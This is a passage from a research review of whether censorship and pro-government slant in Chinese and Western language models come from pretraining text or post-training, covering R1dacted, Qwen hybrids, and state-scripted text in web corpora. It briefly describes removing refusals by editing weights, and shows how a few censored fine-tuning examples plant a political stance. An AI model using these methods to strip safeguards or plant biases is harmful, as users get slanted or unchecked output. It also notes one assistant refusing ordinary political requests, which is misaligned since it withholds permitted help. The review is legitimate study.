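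The Qwen result is good evidence that post-training changed how the model processes these subjects, but the scores don't show what the change does. The tuned model might refuse, repeat the official line or just be more careful. It may also recognise the subjects more clearly, which alone doesn't imply censorship. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to tell politically sensitive prompts from matched ordinary ones. On a sensitive topic left out of their training, the classifiers were right 97.9% of the time for Qwen3-8B and equally accurate for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

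Haselhorst and colleagues write that Qwen's behaviour was deliberately trained in, but they acknowledge in their limitations section that the comparison can't establish intent. The Llama 2 control is also limited, because Alibaba has a legal reason to give Chinese politics special attention during tuning and Meta does not. Testing Llama 2 on a subject to which Meta gave similar attention would show whether such differences are peculiar to Qwen or appear wherever a developer gives a subject special attention during tuning.

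### Two DeepSeek models with one base

DeepSeek made its general assistant V3 and its reasoning model R1 from the same base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so any difference between them must come from later training or from how they are run. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 10,030 English prompts about subjects sensitive in China. R1 censored all of them, and V3 censored 13.4%.

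Those two figures are not directly comparable because R1's behaviour determined which prompts were in the set. Naseh and colleagues collected questions from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write others. They removed any that GPT-4o, o3-mini-high or Llama 3 treated as unsafe, which left questions that Western models would answer. They then kept only the prompts that R1 censored, so R1's censorship rate had to be 100%.

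Suppose two models each censor 300 of the same 1,000 prompts, and 120 of those prompts are censored by both. If a researcher keeps only the 300 prompts that the first model censored, the first model's censorship rate will be 100% and the second's 40%, even though the two censor equally often across the full set. Keeping only the second model's 300 prompts would reverse the result.

Other figures in *R1dacted* suggest that the selection doesn't explain everything. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 of the original questions, and about 1,030 of them are in the final set, so R1 must have censored at least 88% of them before any selection. In a separate test, Naseh and colleagues generated 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive categories, without filtering them by R1's response. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. They didn't run V3 on this balanced set, although that would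 have been the fairest comparison.

The Reddit and Twitter prompts, which make up 90% of the 10,030, are harder to interpret. *R1dacted* doesn't report how many of those posts R1 answered normally, so R1's real rate on them could be far below 100%. V3's rate on the unselected posts could also be lower than 13.4%, because the selection favours prompts that any DeepSeek model is less likely to answer normally.

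Naseh and colleagues also used slightly different criteria for the two models. They counted an R1 answer as censored when the model skipped its usual written reasoning and either refused to answer or gave a stock statement praising China. V3 doesn't write out reasoning, so they judged its answers by content alone. This difference could change how some borderline answers were counted, but probably not enough to bring V3's 13% close to R1's rate.

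*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) includes a small comparison of DeepSeek Chat and R1 that doesn't depend on R1's earlier behaviour. On ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese, DeepSeek Chat passed five and R1 passed none. In English, DeepSeek Chat passed only one, so R1 could hardly do worse. The paper doesn't specify the version of DeepSeek Chat, so it may not have had exactly the same base as R1. The difference in Chinese is in the same direction as in the larger study, but ten questions are too few to measure its size.

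Together, these tests make it likely that post-training greatly increased censorship in R1 compared with V3. A small amount of tuning data can be enough to cause such a change. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 fine-tuning examples, the tuned Qwen model censored its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. But they didn't test DeepSeek-V3-Base, so V3's tuning may have introduced the 13% of censored answers, reduced a higher rate in the base model or left the rate unchanged.

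The selection also affects *R1dacted*'s comparison of languages. After translation, R1 censored 99.6% of the prompts in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have emphasized some languages less when it trained R1 to censor. That may be right, but they had chosen prompts that R1 censored in English, so English was bound to have the highest rate. Even in English, R1 could have censored less than 100% of them on a second run.

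### Which of these differences are about values?

A question about the 1989 crackdown in Beijing can test whether a model has learned that soldiers killed protesters, whether it discloses this when asked, and whether it judges the crackdown to have been justified, wrong or a matter on which people disagree. Only the last of these directly tests the model's values.

Missing knowledge may result from someone else's choice about the corpus, but it isn't a priority that the model expresses. Unwillingness to answer is harder to classify. It shows that the model puts something ahead of informing the user on that subject, but many assistants also decline to discuss subjects for reasons unrelated to China. In *InfoOps Bench*, Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests involving facts critical of China and only 70% of ordinary political ones. *InfoOps Bench* attributes the lower figure to general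 caution about politics, so the difference is poor evidence that Claude values criticism of China above other political speech.

In *R1dacted*, only 2.7% of R1's censored answers were refusals. The rest were stock statements, such as the claim that Taiwan has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. Such an answer takes a side, so it counts as an expressed position even if the model merely learned to repeat it.

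Frank's results suggest that Chinese developers may be moving from refusals to answers that favour the Chinese government. In one family, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while answers moved to the top of Frank's scale for favouring the government. The family is apparently Qwen, the only one in the main set of nine models with three generations, the newest being Qwen3.5. Counting only refusals would wrongly suggest that the difference from Western models had disappeared. The change fits the Chinese standard's requirement that models answer most questions about the country, but there is no evidence that the standard caused it.

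The scores for political slant are approximate. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned them, and Frank found in a related test that AI judges reported evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. Small sets of questions can also give misleading results. A first screening with eight prompts per condition suggested that many models treated Chinese subjects differently, but with 32 prompts the effect remained in only a few Chinese models.

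Ko's Taiwan test mixes knowledge and judgement in a single score. Some of the ten questions have factual answers, such as the name of Taiwan's president. Others, such as whether Taiwan is a country, are politically disputed. An answer passes only if it acknowledges the sovereignty of the Republic of China, so a model that neutrally describes the competing claims can fail. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the test measures agreement with one side's position. GPT-5.2 passed all ten questions in both languages, while Qwen3 Max passed none in either.

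Ko also found that DeepSeek, Qwen2.5 and Kimi did worse in English than in Chinese, and took this as a sign that developers intentionally trained them to spread official narratives abroad. For Qwen2.5 and Kimi, the difference was a single question. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English. Both results can be true, since a model might refuse less in English and still give more answers that fail Ko's test, but neither shows what the developers intended.

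Researchers can test whether a censored answer reflects a broader value by asking about similar events elsewhere. Frank paired 32 questions on Chinese subjects with foreign parallels. One pair matched the Tiananmen crackdown with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, and another matched the camps in Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. On 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but not its parallel. If the models had learned to put public order above the right to protest, they should have defended the American authorities as well. The pattern looks more like a rule about particular subjects than a broader value.

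One could object that defending only one government is itself a value, namely loyalty to that country. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) offers some support for this. It looks for internal features that one model has and another lacks, and reports one in Qwen3-8B that affects alignment with Communist Party narratives and one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that affects claims of American superiority. So Chinese models may not be the only ones partial to their developer's country. But the paper compares two post-trained models, so either feature could have formed during pretraining.

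Even if this loyalty counts as a value, it appears to be narrow, since post-trained Chinese models still leaned towards American answers on the WVS moral questions. Tracing the political answers to post-training therefore doesn't show where a model's views on divorce, hierarchy or religion come from.

To compare political judgement before and after post-training, researchers would need to ask the base and post-trained versions of Qwen and Llama the same evaluative questions about matched events, such as whether the government was right to use force in Beijing and at Kent State. Factual questions about the same events would show whether a model that gives no judgement lacks the knowledge to form one.

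## Models that combine one country's base with another country's tuning

Llama models tuned on Chinese data and Qwen models tuned outside China already exist, and these hybrids can help separate the effects of the base model from those of tuning. If a Qwen model tuned in Japan still repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan, the position probably came from the Qwen checkpoint it started from. If a Llama model begins to repeat it after training on DeepSeek's data, the tuning is the cause. Results from most of these hybrids suggest that censorship comes from post-training, as did the difference between DeepSeek's V3 and R1. But some hybrids may have started from a model that its developer had already tuned, and those provide much weaker evidence about the base.

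### Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers

DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. The smaller of the two Llama versions, with 8 billion parameters, started from the base model Llama-3.1-8B, according to *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), so it combines an American base directly with Chinese tuning. The 70-billion-parameter version started from Llama 3.3, which Meta released only as a tuned model, so DeepSeek's training was added to Meta's.

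Naseh and colleagues gave all six models the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. The Llama 8B version censored 0.25% of them and the larger Llama version 0.15%, or roughly 25 and 15 prompts. The four Qwen versions censored between 0.26% and 0.30%. Most of the censored prompts were about the Tiananmen massacre. Qwen 7B censored 0.29%, so a Chinese and an American starting model of similar size censored almost the same share of prompts after the same training.

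In Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment, just ten censored examples made a Qwen model censor 82% of new questions, so censored answers were probably a tiny share of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. The hybrids seem to have received R1's training in reasoning without most of its political training, so they can't show how the political part would affect a Western base, or whether Llama resists Chinese censorship.

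These models may provide more evidence about Qwen. If DeepSeek started from Qwen's base checkpoints, they show that a Qwen base model can become an assistant that hardly ever censors its answers to such prompts, without Alibaba's post-training. That would be evidence that the pretraining corpus alone is not enough to cause the censorship.

The smaller Llama version also responded to political prompts in *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (Chen, 2025), answering all 300. Its bias score was 0.246, compared with 0.359 for R1 and 0.208 to 0.238 for OpenAI's o1 and two Claude models. But the score combines partisanship, relevance, emotional tone and objectivity, so readers can't tell from a low value which side an answer favors. Chen also didn't test Llama before distillation.

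### Conflicting results for the larger Llama version

Two other tests found heavy censorship in the 70-billion-parameter version. According to the model page for *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, from the American company Perplexity AI, DeepSeek's version scored 80.53 on Perplexity's own China censorship test, and 0.2 after Perplexity tuned it again. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's version refused topics in all 11 of their categories of subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as protests and the Chinese political system, while Llama 3.3 refused topics in none. If these results are right, DeepSeek's training did transfer censorship to an American model.

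Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Perplexity counted evasive and "overly sanitized" answers as well as refusals, and it had an interest in showing a large improvement. Rager and colleagues searched for topics that the model refuses, so their result shows that the refusals exist but not how common they are in ordinary use.

The rest may come from how the teams ran the model. In the sample that Rager and colleagues examined, the model skipped its written reasoning in 96% of its refusals, while the distilled models that Naseh and colleagues tested almost never skipped it. The software that formats a prompt can start the reasoning for the model, which would make skipping less likely.

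Refusals also depended on numerical precision. Perplexity's retuned version refused topics in ten of the 11 categories when Rager and colleagues ran it with weights compressed to 8-bit numbers, and in none at the original precision. The tuning apparently suppressed the refusals without removing their cause. Because the results vary this much with settings, neither 0.15% nor 80.53 should be taken as the model's true rate.

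### Llama-3-Chinese in the November 2025 comparison

Only one of the hybrids has a published result on values more broadly. In their November 2025 comparison of Chinese and Western models, Liu and colleagues reported that Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct leaned towards Chinese survey answers, while Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct leaned towards American ones. The base model, Llama-3-8B, leaned less in either direction.

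In an earlier experiment, reported in *Towards realistic evaluation of cultural value alignment in large language models*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 613 questions from American surveys and 540 from Chinese ones. They told each model to answer as a citizen of one country, living in a randomly chosen part of it, and repeated each survey 20 times with varied settings. The table gives their results as the distance between the models' answers and people's, averaged over the two countries, so lower numbers mean a closer match.

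| Model | All nine values | Individualism | Power distance | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 1.76 | 2.11 | 2.32 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct | 1.13 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| Dolphin-2.9.1-Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Overall, the Chinese tuning produced a closer match than Meta's, but both tunings worsened the match on tradition. Dolphin, a Llama model tuned by Cognitive Computations, came closest of all, so a model doesn't need Chinese tuning to do well on this test.

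The improvement over the base model is hard to interpret because the base model often gave no usable answer, so some of the gain must come from learning to respond. In another test in the November paper, the base model did better than the instruct model. Its predicted answer shares on WVS questions had a similarity of 0.765 to the real ones, compared with 0.613 for the instruct model. But replacing the country in the prompt with a different one lowered the base model's score by only 0.001, so it can't have been using much knowledge about particular countries.

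There is also a problem with the distance measure, which the 2025 survey experiment defines as

D = Σ_i p(i) ln(P_model(i)/P_human(i))

Here p(i) is the share of the model's answers that go to option i, and P_model(i) and P_human(i) are the cumulative shares for all options up to and including i. At the last option both cumulative shares are 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A model that always picked the last option would therefore have a distance of 0 from any population. If the code follows the published formula, a preference for later options could make a model look well aligned.

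The starting checkpoint is also uncertain. The model card for Llama Chinese Community and AtomEcho's *Llama3-Chinese-8B-Instruct* describes a Chinese fine-tune "based on" Llama3-8B, which could mean Meta's base model or its instruct version. In either case, the Chinese tuning is the most likely source of the Chinese lean, because the base had no clear lean and the instruct version leaned American.

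The tuning may have changed only the model's ability to play a Chinese citizen. Liu and colleagues didn't test the model without assigning it a nationality. That may be why their result differs from Ryan and colleagues' finding on Yi-6B-Chat, which answered without a persona and did not move towards Chinese opinion despite its Chinese tuning data.

### Qwen2 tuned outside China

The best-known early test of a Chinese base model with foreign tuning is Leonard Lin's *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (2024). Lin collected about 95 questions that Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct reliably refused to answer in English. Refusals fell by over 80% when the same questions were asked in Chinese, but the answers often gave the Chinese government's position. For example, the model always refused an English question about detention camps in Xinjiang, while its Chinese answer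 described the camps as a lie.

Lin then altered the model's weights to suppress refusals. The refusal rate fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, but the new English answers tended to repeat the official line the model had already given in Chinese. So Qwen2-7B-Instruct had learned both to refuse and to take a position, and suppressing the refusals did not remove the position.

Cognitive Computations instead made its Dolphin models from the Qwen2 base. According to Lin, these didn't seem to have significant problems of this kind, and perhaps had none. That is consistent with Alibaba's post-training causing the problems, but it is an impression, since Lin gave no refusal count for Dolphin. Lin also described the Dolphin models as "unaligned". If their makers tuned them to refuse as little as possible, they would answer freely regardless of what the base had learned. The apparent absence of official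 positions is better evidence, because suppressing refusals in Alibaba's own version had not removed them. Lin still advised users to test for problems left over from pretraining.

### Japanese models built on Qwen

Some models tuned outside China still keep official positions. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) tested 25 open models, including four that Japanese companies had built on Qwen, on 300 questions in Chinese. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published for checking models against China's safety rules. Ito and Takaguchi counted refusals and stock reservations such as "As an AI language model".

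| Models | Number tested | Average rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% | 0–67% |
| Japanese, built on Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0–35.7% |
| Llama | 4 | 5.8% | 0–21.3% |

Two of the four Japanese models declined or hedged on 0% of the questions, one on 11% and one on 35.7%. These rates alone don't prove Chinese influence, because many of the questions are requests for help with things that other developers also discourage, such as spreading false information. Llama 2 13B declined or hedged on 21.3%, a higher rate than that of three of the Japanese models.

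The wording of the answers is more informative than these rates. The model with the 11% rate answered that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China", and the one with the 35.7% rate described the Uyghur independence movement as illegal and violent. Ito and Takaguchi tested the models only in Chinese, so Japanese users, who would mostly write in Japanese, might see such answers less often.

### Does the starting checkpoint explain the difference?

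Given Lin's test, a plausible explanation is that the two Japanese models with official positions started from Alibaba's tuned versions and the other two from its base models. Outsiders can't check this because Ito and Takaguchi withheld the four models' names. Their list of 19 Japanese models built on Chinese ones doesn't settle the question either. It names an instruct version of Qwen as the starting point for only one model, but it also lists four Axcxept models with "Instruct" in their own names under plain Qwen names, which may be shorthand for instruct versions.

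All four tested models had also gone through continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model to predict a large amount of new text, here in Japanese. Developers commonly fine-tune the model afterwards but rarely publish the details. Enough Japanese text might overwrite official positions even in a model that Alibaba had tuned, while less might leave them intact. If one of the models with official positions was built on a Qwen base model, those positions might have come from Alibaba's pretraining corpus, which the simple explanation assumes is not their source.

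A tuned model's positions also don't always survive further tuning. Perplexity made the full-size R1-1776 from R1 itself, using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. R1-1776 gave no censored answers to the 10,030 prompts in the test by Naseh and colleagues. Whether later tuning covers the censored subjects may matter as much as which model it starts from.

Published models would allow a better test. The Japanese company rinna has released a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model called Bakeneko, along with two instruct versions. Researchers could put the same 300 questions to Alibaba's base and instruct models and to each of rinna's releases. This would help show where in training the official answers appear or disappear.

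### The four combinations side by side

| | Tuned outside China | Tuned in China |
|---|---|---|
| Started from Llama | Llama 3.3 70B refused topics in none of 11 sensitive categories. Llama-3-8B-Instruct leaned towards American survey answers. | R1-distilled Llama censored 0.15–0.25% of R1's prompts, but the 70B version refused topics in all 11 categories. Llama-3-Chinese leaned towards Chinese survey answers. |
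| Started from Qwen | Dolphin Qwen2 seemed to show little official behaviour. Four Japanese models declined or hedged on 0%, 0%, 11% and 35.7% of questions. | Qwen2-7B-Instruct refused nearly all of about 95 selected questions. Nine Qwen models declined or hedged on 29.7–67% of the Japanese study's questions. |

The political results in the right-hand column and the bottom row fit tuning as the main cause of censorship, but subtracting one cell from another wouldn't give tuning's share, because the prompts differ. R1's prompts are ones that R1 censors, Lin's are ones that Qwen2-7B-Instruct refuses, and the Japanese study's come from a compliance test. A model with a rate of 0.25% on one set isn't necessarily less censored than a model with 35.7% on another. Each hybrid cell also contains only a few models, and only DeepSeek's distillation trained both a Chinese and a Western model on the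 same data. Laboratory runs with matched data avoid the problem of differing training data.

The table also has no result on broader values for a Chinese base tuned elsewhere. Political answers can't reliably stand in for one, because a model's answers about divorce or obedience probably depend on far more of its training text and could remain after tuning that removes every official statement. The Dolphin models could be used to test this, because Cognitive Computations has tuned both Llama 3 and Qwen2 with closely related versions of its method. Liu and colleagues have survey results for the Llama version. Giving the Qwen version the same questions, without assigning either model a nationality, would show how much their values differ when the tuning is nearly the same.

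## Chinese state-scripted text in pretraining corpora

The hybrid models suggest that post-training causes most of the censorship in Chinese models, but they don't show what happens when only the pretraining text changes. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by training an American base model on different kinds of Chinese text and giving every version the same post-training. Text scripted by the Chinese state made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government. This result is the strongest evidence so far that pretraining text can change a model's political stance. But the same text is widespread on the open web, so Western models learn from it too.

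### State text in a web corpus

CulturaX is an open training corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens taken from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Waight and colleagues searched its Chinese part for passages from two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

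Documents were compared by counting the five-word sequences in each and calculating the cosine similarity of the counts, the measure Haslett and colleagues applied to survey answers. If two documents each contain 200 different sequences and share 40 of them, their similarity is 0.2, the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other 95%.

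About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched state-scripted text. By the same method, only 0.13% matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched state-scripted text, depending on the keyword. The rate for documents about football or the weather was close to the overall rate.

Most of the matched documents repeated passages rather than whole articles, and only 12% came from known government or news sites. A developer therefore couldn't remove this text just by blocking state websites. But not every match is propaganda, since a foreign news report that quotes a Party statement at length could also count.

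### Did commercial models learn it?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their corpora, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised state phrases. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state collections and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages, and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. A phrase counted as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the model's completion into the real ending.

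The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. Although party slogans are formulaic, the endings of the state phrases should have been harder to guess, because only 6% of the state phrases had a single continuation in CulturaX, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. The rates can't be used to estimate how much state text the companies used, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise.

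*Memorization Evidence* (2026), on the study's companion website, reports higher rates for newer models and also covers Qwen3-Max and two DeepSeek models. Some of the increase may come from letting the newer models write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The scoring looked for the ending anywhere in the completion, so longer completions had more chances to match.

### Changing the pretraining text but not the tuning

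For the training experiment, Waight and colleagues used the base version of Llama 2 13B. It had seen very little Chinese text, so it had probably learned little or nothing from Chinese state media. They continued pretraining three copies of the model, each on a different corpus. The first corpus was scripted news. The second was unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. The third was random Chinese pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with state text excluded.

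Each copy trained on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400 examples. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then gave every saved version and the original Llama 2 the same supervised fine-tuning on 6,706 mostly English instructions and answers.

Finally, every version answered 144 Chinese-language questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with the one from the original Llama, which had received only the fine-tuning, and picked the answer that was more positive about China. If the extra text had made no difference, each side would have won about half the comparisons. The version trained on only 6,400 scripted examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, won almost 80%.

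That figure shows how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much. A model that became slightly more positive on most questions could score as high as one that started repeating slogans. The table below summarises two of the answers the researchers translated, both from versions trained on all 64,000 examples.

| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
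|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Random web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a "multi-party system" |
| Unscripted news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but many of the rules are unfair |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes |

Training on random Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable, so some of the change comes from Chinese text in general, but scripted news had a larger effect. Unscripted news changed the answers less than scripted news did, even though it covered similar topics and also came from newspapers under state control, so the scripting itself seems to matter. However, the topic categories were broad, and two articles on local politics could describe very different events. The order also doesn't hold for every question. On local elections, the version trained on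 unscripted news gave the most critical answer of the four.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It was also large in traditional Chinese characters and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, but it was smaller in English. Answers about other countries changed much less. A replication with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

The same amount of state text would probably have a smaller effect in ordinary pretraining than it did in this experiment. The state articles came last here, and recent text tends to influence models more. A commercial developer would mix such articles with trillions of other tokens and then do far more post-training, including preference tuning, which this experiment left out.

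Waight and colleagues changed the base model and kept the fine-tuning fixed. This isolates the part of a difference that depends on the base model, at least for this one small fine-tuning. They didn't score the models before fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show how large the differences were at the base stage.

In the same study, translating the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese reduced the effect of all three corpora on the answers. The content of the instructions stayed the same, so in this case the effects of the corpus and the tuning don't simply add up. Two developers could therefore pretrain on the same state text and release models with different political leanings, even if neither included any politics in the tuning.

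### The same question in Chinese and in English

If commercial models have learned from state text, they should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 in both languages about Chinese leaders and institutions. They translated each pair of answers into a single language, so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each had come from. The assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. Many of those questions had a clearly more favourable answer in one language or the other, but these differences cancelled out in the average.

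With AI judges and a larger set of questions, the Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users gave similar results. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when answering in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

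These findings are consistent with influence from state media, but other causes could produce them too. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China even when no official tells them to. An assistant may also treat a question in Chinese as a sign that the user is Chinese, and adapt its answer accordingly. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their findings could have a more benign explanation, and base their conclusion on how well the findings fit together.

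### Two scripts for one language

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) compares texts with different exposure to censorship without switching between English and Chinese. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. The same sentence can be written in either script, but a model receives different character codes. If mainland censorship has shaped the simplified text in the corpora, answers in that script should be closer to what censors allow.

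Ahmed and colleagues gave seven Western models prompts of the form "Tell me about" followed by a subject. The test set had 1,147 subjects, including censored keywords and the names of political prisoners, and 491 random nouns served as a control. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in simplified Chinese mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its answer in traditional Chinese described camps and genocide.

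They report evidence of censorship bias in every model, but the evidence is less convincing than it sounds. One of their four measures was the refusal rate, and they counted a significant difference in either direction as evidence. For questions asked in Chinese, the models actually refused more often in traditional characters (9,835 times) than in simplified ones (7,850). The other three measures were the strength of opinion in an answer, the associations between subjects and positive or negative words, and a classifier trained to tell Baidu's censored encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia. Across the seven models, with prompts in both Chinese and English, these three measures gave 42 tests. Twenty were significant for the sensitive subjects and 15 for the random nouns, which censors have little reason to censor.

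The two scripts therefore lead to different answers, but censorship can't explain all of the difference. Regional writing habits and the amount of text in each script could also contribute. The best evidence for censorship is that six of the seven models wrote more positively about pro-government subjects in simplified characters. The comparison may also miss some of censorship's influence, because the traditional answers aren't a clean control. In the Llama experiment, training on scripted news in simplified characters had a large effect on answers in traditional ones.

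### Beyond China

If state media can influence models through the corpus, the effect shouldn't be limited to China. Waight and colleagues therefore studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a national language. They asked two GPT and two Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable the answers in its own language tended to be compared with the English ones. The pattern was mostly absent when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so these languages don't produce more positive answers about every government.

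*Cross-National Audit*, also on the companion website, confirmed the relationship in newer models. The evidence is still a correlation across 37 countries, and countries with little press freedom also differ in wealth, in how much text they put online and in how people talk about politics. The Llama experiment is better evidence of a cause, but it covers only Chinese text.

### Bias tied to a language and bias tied to a developer

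A model can have a bias tied to the language, favouring China more in Chinese than in English, or a bias tied to its developer, favouring China more than other models do in the same language. A single pair of answers can't separate the two, as these invented scores for favourability to China show.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Gap between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western model | 30 | 50 | 20 |
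| Chinese model | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| Gap between developers | 50 | 35 | |

The Chinese model is more favourable in both languages, but has a smaller gap between them. Someone who looked only at that gap would conclude that it was the less biased model.

*Model Audit* repeated the comparison of Chinese and English answers on nine current models, and all nine were more favourable to China in Chinese. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese answer was more favourable in only 59% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference, because its English answers already described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy".

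The researchers therefore also compared the models with one another in each language, and put all 18 combinations of model and language on one scale. They used the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each combination a score s so that

odds that i is more favourable than j = exp(s_i − s_j)

According to *Cross-Model Audit*, V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. This means it would be judged more favourable in about 98% of comparisons with an average competitor. In the original study, DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions in both languages. Both newer audits left out questions that a model refused to answer. V4 Pro refused 22.5% of questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%, so the results may not hold for the most contested subjects.

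These results agree with those of Pan and Xu, who found that refusal rates differed more between Chinese and other models than between languages. DeepSeek has a large bias tied to its developer. Exposure to ordinary web text probably can't explain this bias, because such text had less effect in English in the Llama experiment. Post-training is therefore a plausible source, but a corpus with a lot of official material, including English translations, could have a similar effect.

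The gap between Chinese and Western base models can depend on the language of the question. If both sets of developers pretrain on state-coordinated text from the web, their base models may both praise Chinese institutions when asked in Chinese, and show almost no gap because they have absorbed the same bias. This bias would be much weaker in English, so researchers who asked only in English might miss it, while those who asked only in Chinese could mistake the small gap for neutrality. Researchers need to ask in both languages, before and after post-training.

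The findings concern attitudes to governments, and it's unclear how far they extend to other values. Haslett and colleagues found that asking World Values Survey questions in Chinese moved models' answers only modestly towards those of Chinese respondents. State newspapers also cover family and duty, but Waight and colleagues didn't test whether scripted articles change a model's answers about divorce or obedience.

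### What is unknown about Chinese developers' corpora

Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has published its pretraining corpus, so nobody outside the companies knows how much state-coordinated text it contains. The share could well be higher than in Western corpora, because Chinese rules require developers to filter their training data, and removing criticism raises the proportion of official text. For example, if 24 of 100 documents about a leader contain state text and a filter removes 25 of the others, the share rises from 24% to 32%.

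Developers can also get this material easily. Waight and colleagues took their Xuexi Qiangguo articles from MNBVC, a collection of Chinese text that anyone can download. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department. This doesn't show that Alibaba trained Qwen on the articles, and a developer that wants varied, high-quality text might well remove thousands of near-identical ones.

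A Qwen base model's accurate answers on censored topics don't show which judgements its corpus favours. To investigate this, researchers could use published Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama base checkpoints and measure the probability each assigns to the real endings of the 1,000 state phrases, relative to those of ordinary Chinese phrases. This would give a rough measure of exposure to state text. They could then have the same models complete passages that judge Chinese institutions, in Chinese and in English. If the English completions from DeepSeek's V4-Pro-Base were already far more favourable to China than those from Llama, post-training couldn't be the main source of DeepSeek's lean.

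## Experiments that apply the same tuning data to different base models

Waight and colleagues changed the text that one base model learned from and kept its fine-tuning the same. Other researchers have applied the same tuning data to models from different developers, including Llama and Qwen, with results that seem to conflict. In one study, supervised fine-tuning quickly gave both families similar stances on contested subjects. In two others, differences between the starting models remained after identical training.

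### What shared tuning data can isolate

The public Qwen and Llama assistants differ in both base and tuning. If both bases receive the same tuning s, the remaining gap is

v(C,s) − v(W,s)

where C is the Chinese base and W the Western one. The tuning examples are now identical, so they can't explain this gap by themselves. Either the models started apart or they reacted differently to the same examples, and measuring them before and after tuning helps to tell which.

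Applying two tuning datasets to both base models is even better, since it lets researchers compare all four combinations on the same test. Existing results for the public hybrid models don't allow this comparison because they come from different prompts.

A gap that remains after shared tuning may not come from the pretraining corpus, because the base models also differ in size and design. Some experiments start from models that the developer has already tuned, so the gap may partly reflect that earlier tuning.

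### How *Value Drifts* measures a stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started from four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each model separately on each of two public SFT datasets. One was about 256,000 English examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbot. The other was Alpaca, which has about 47,000 training examples with answers written by an older OpenAI model.

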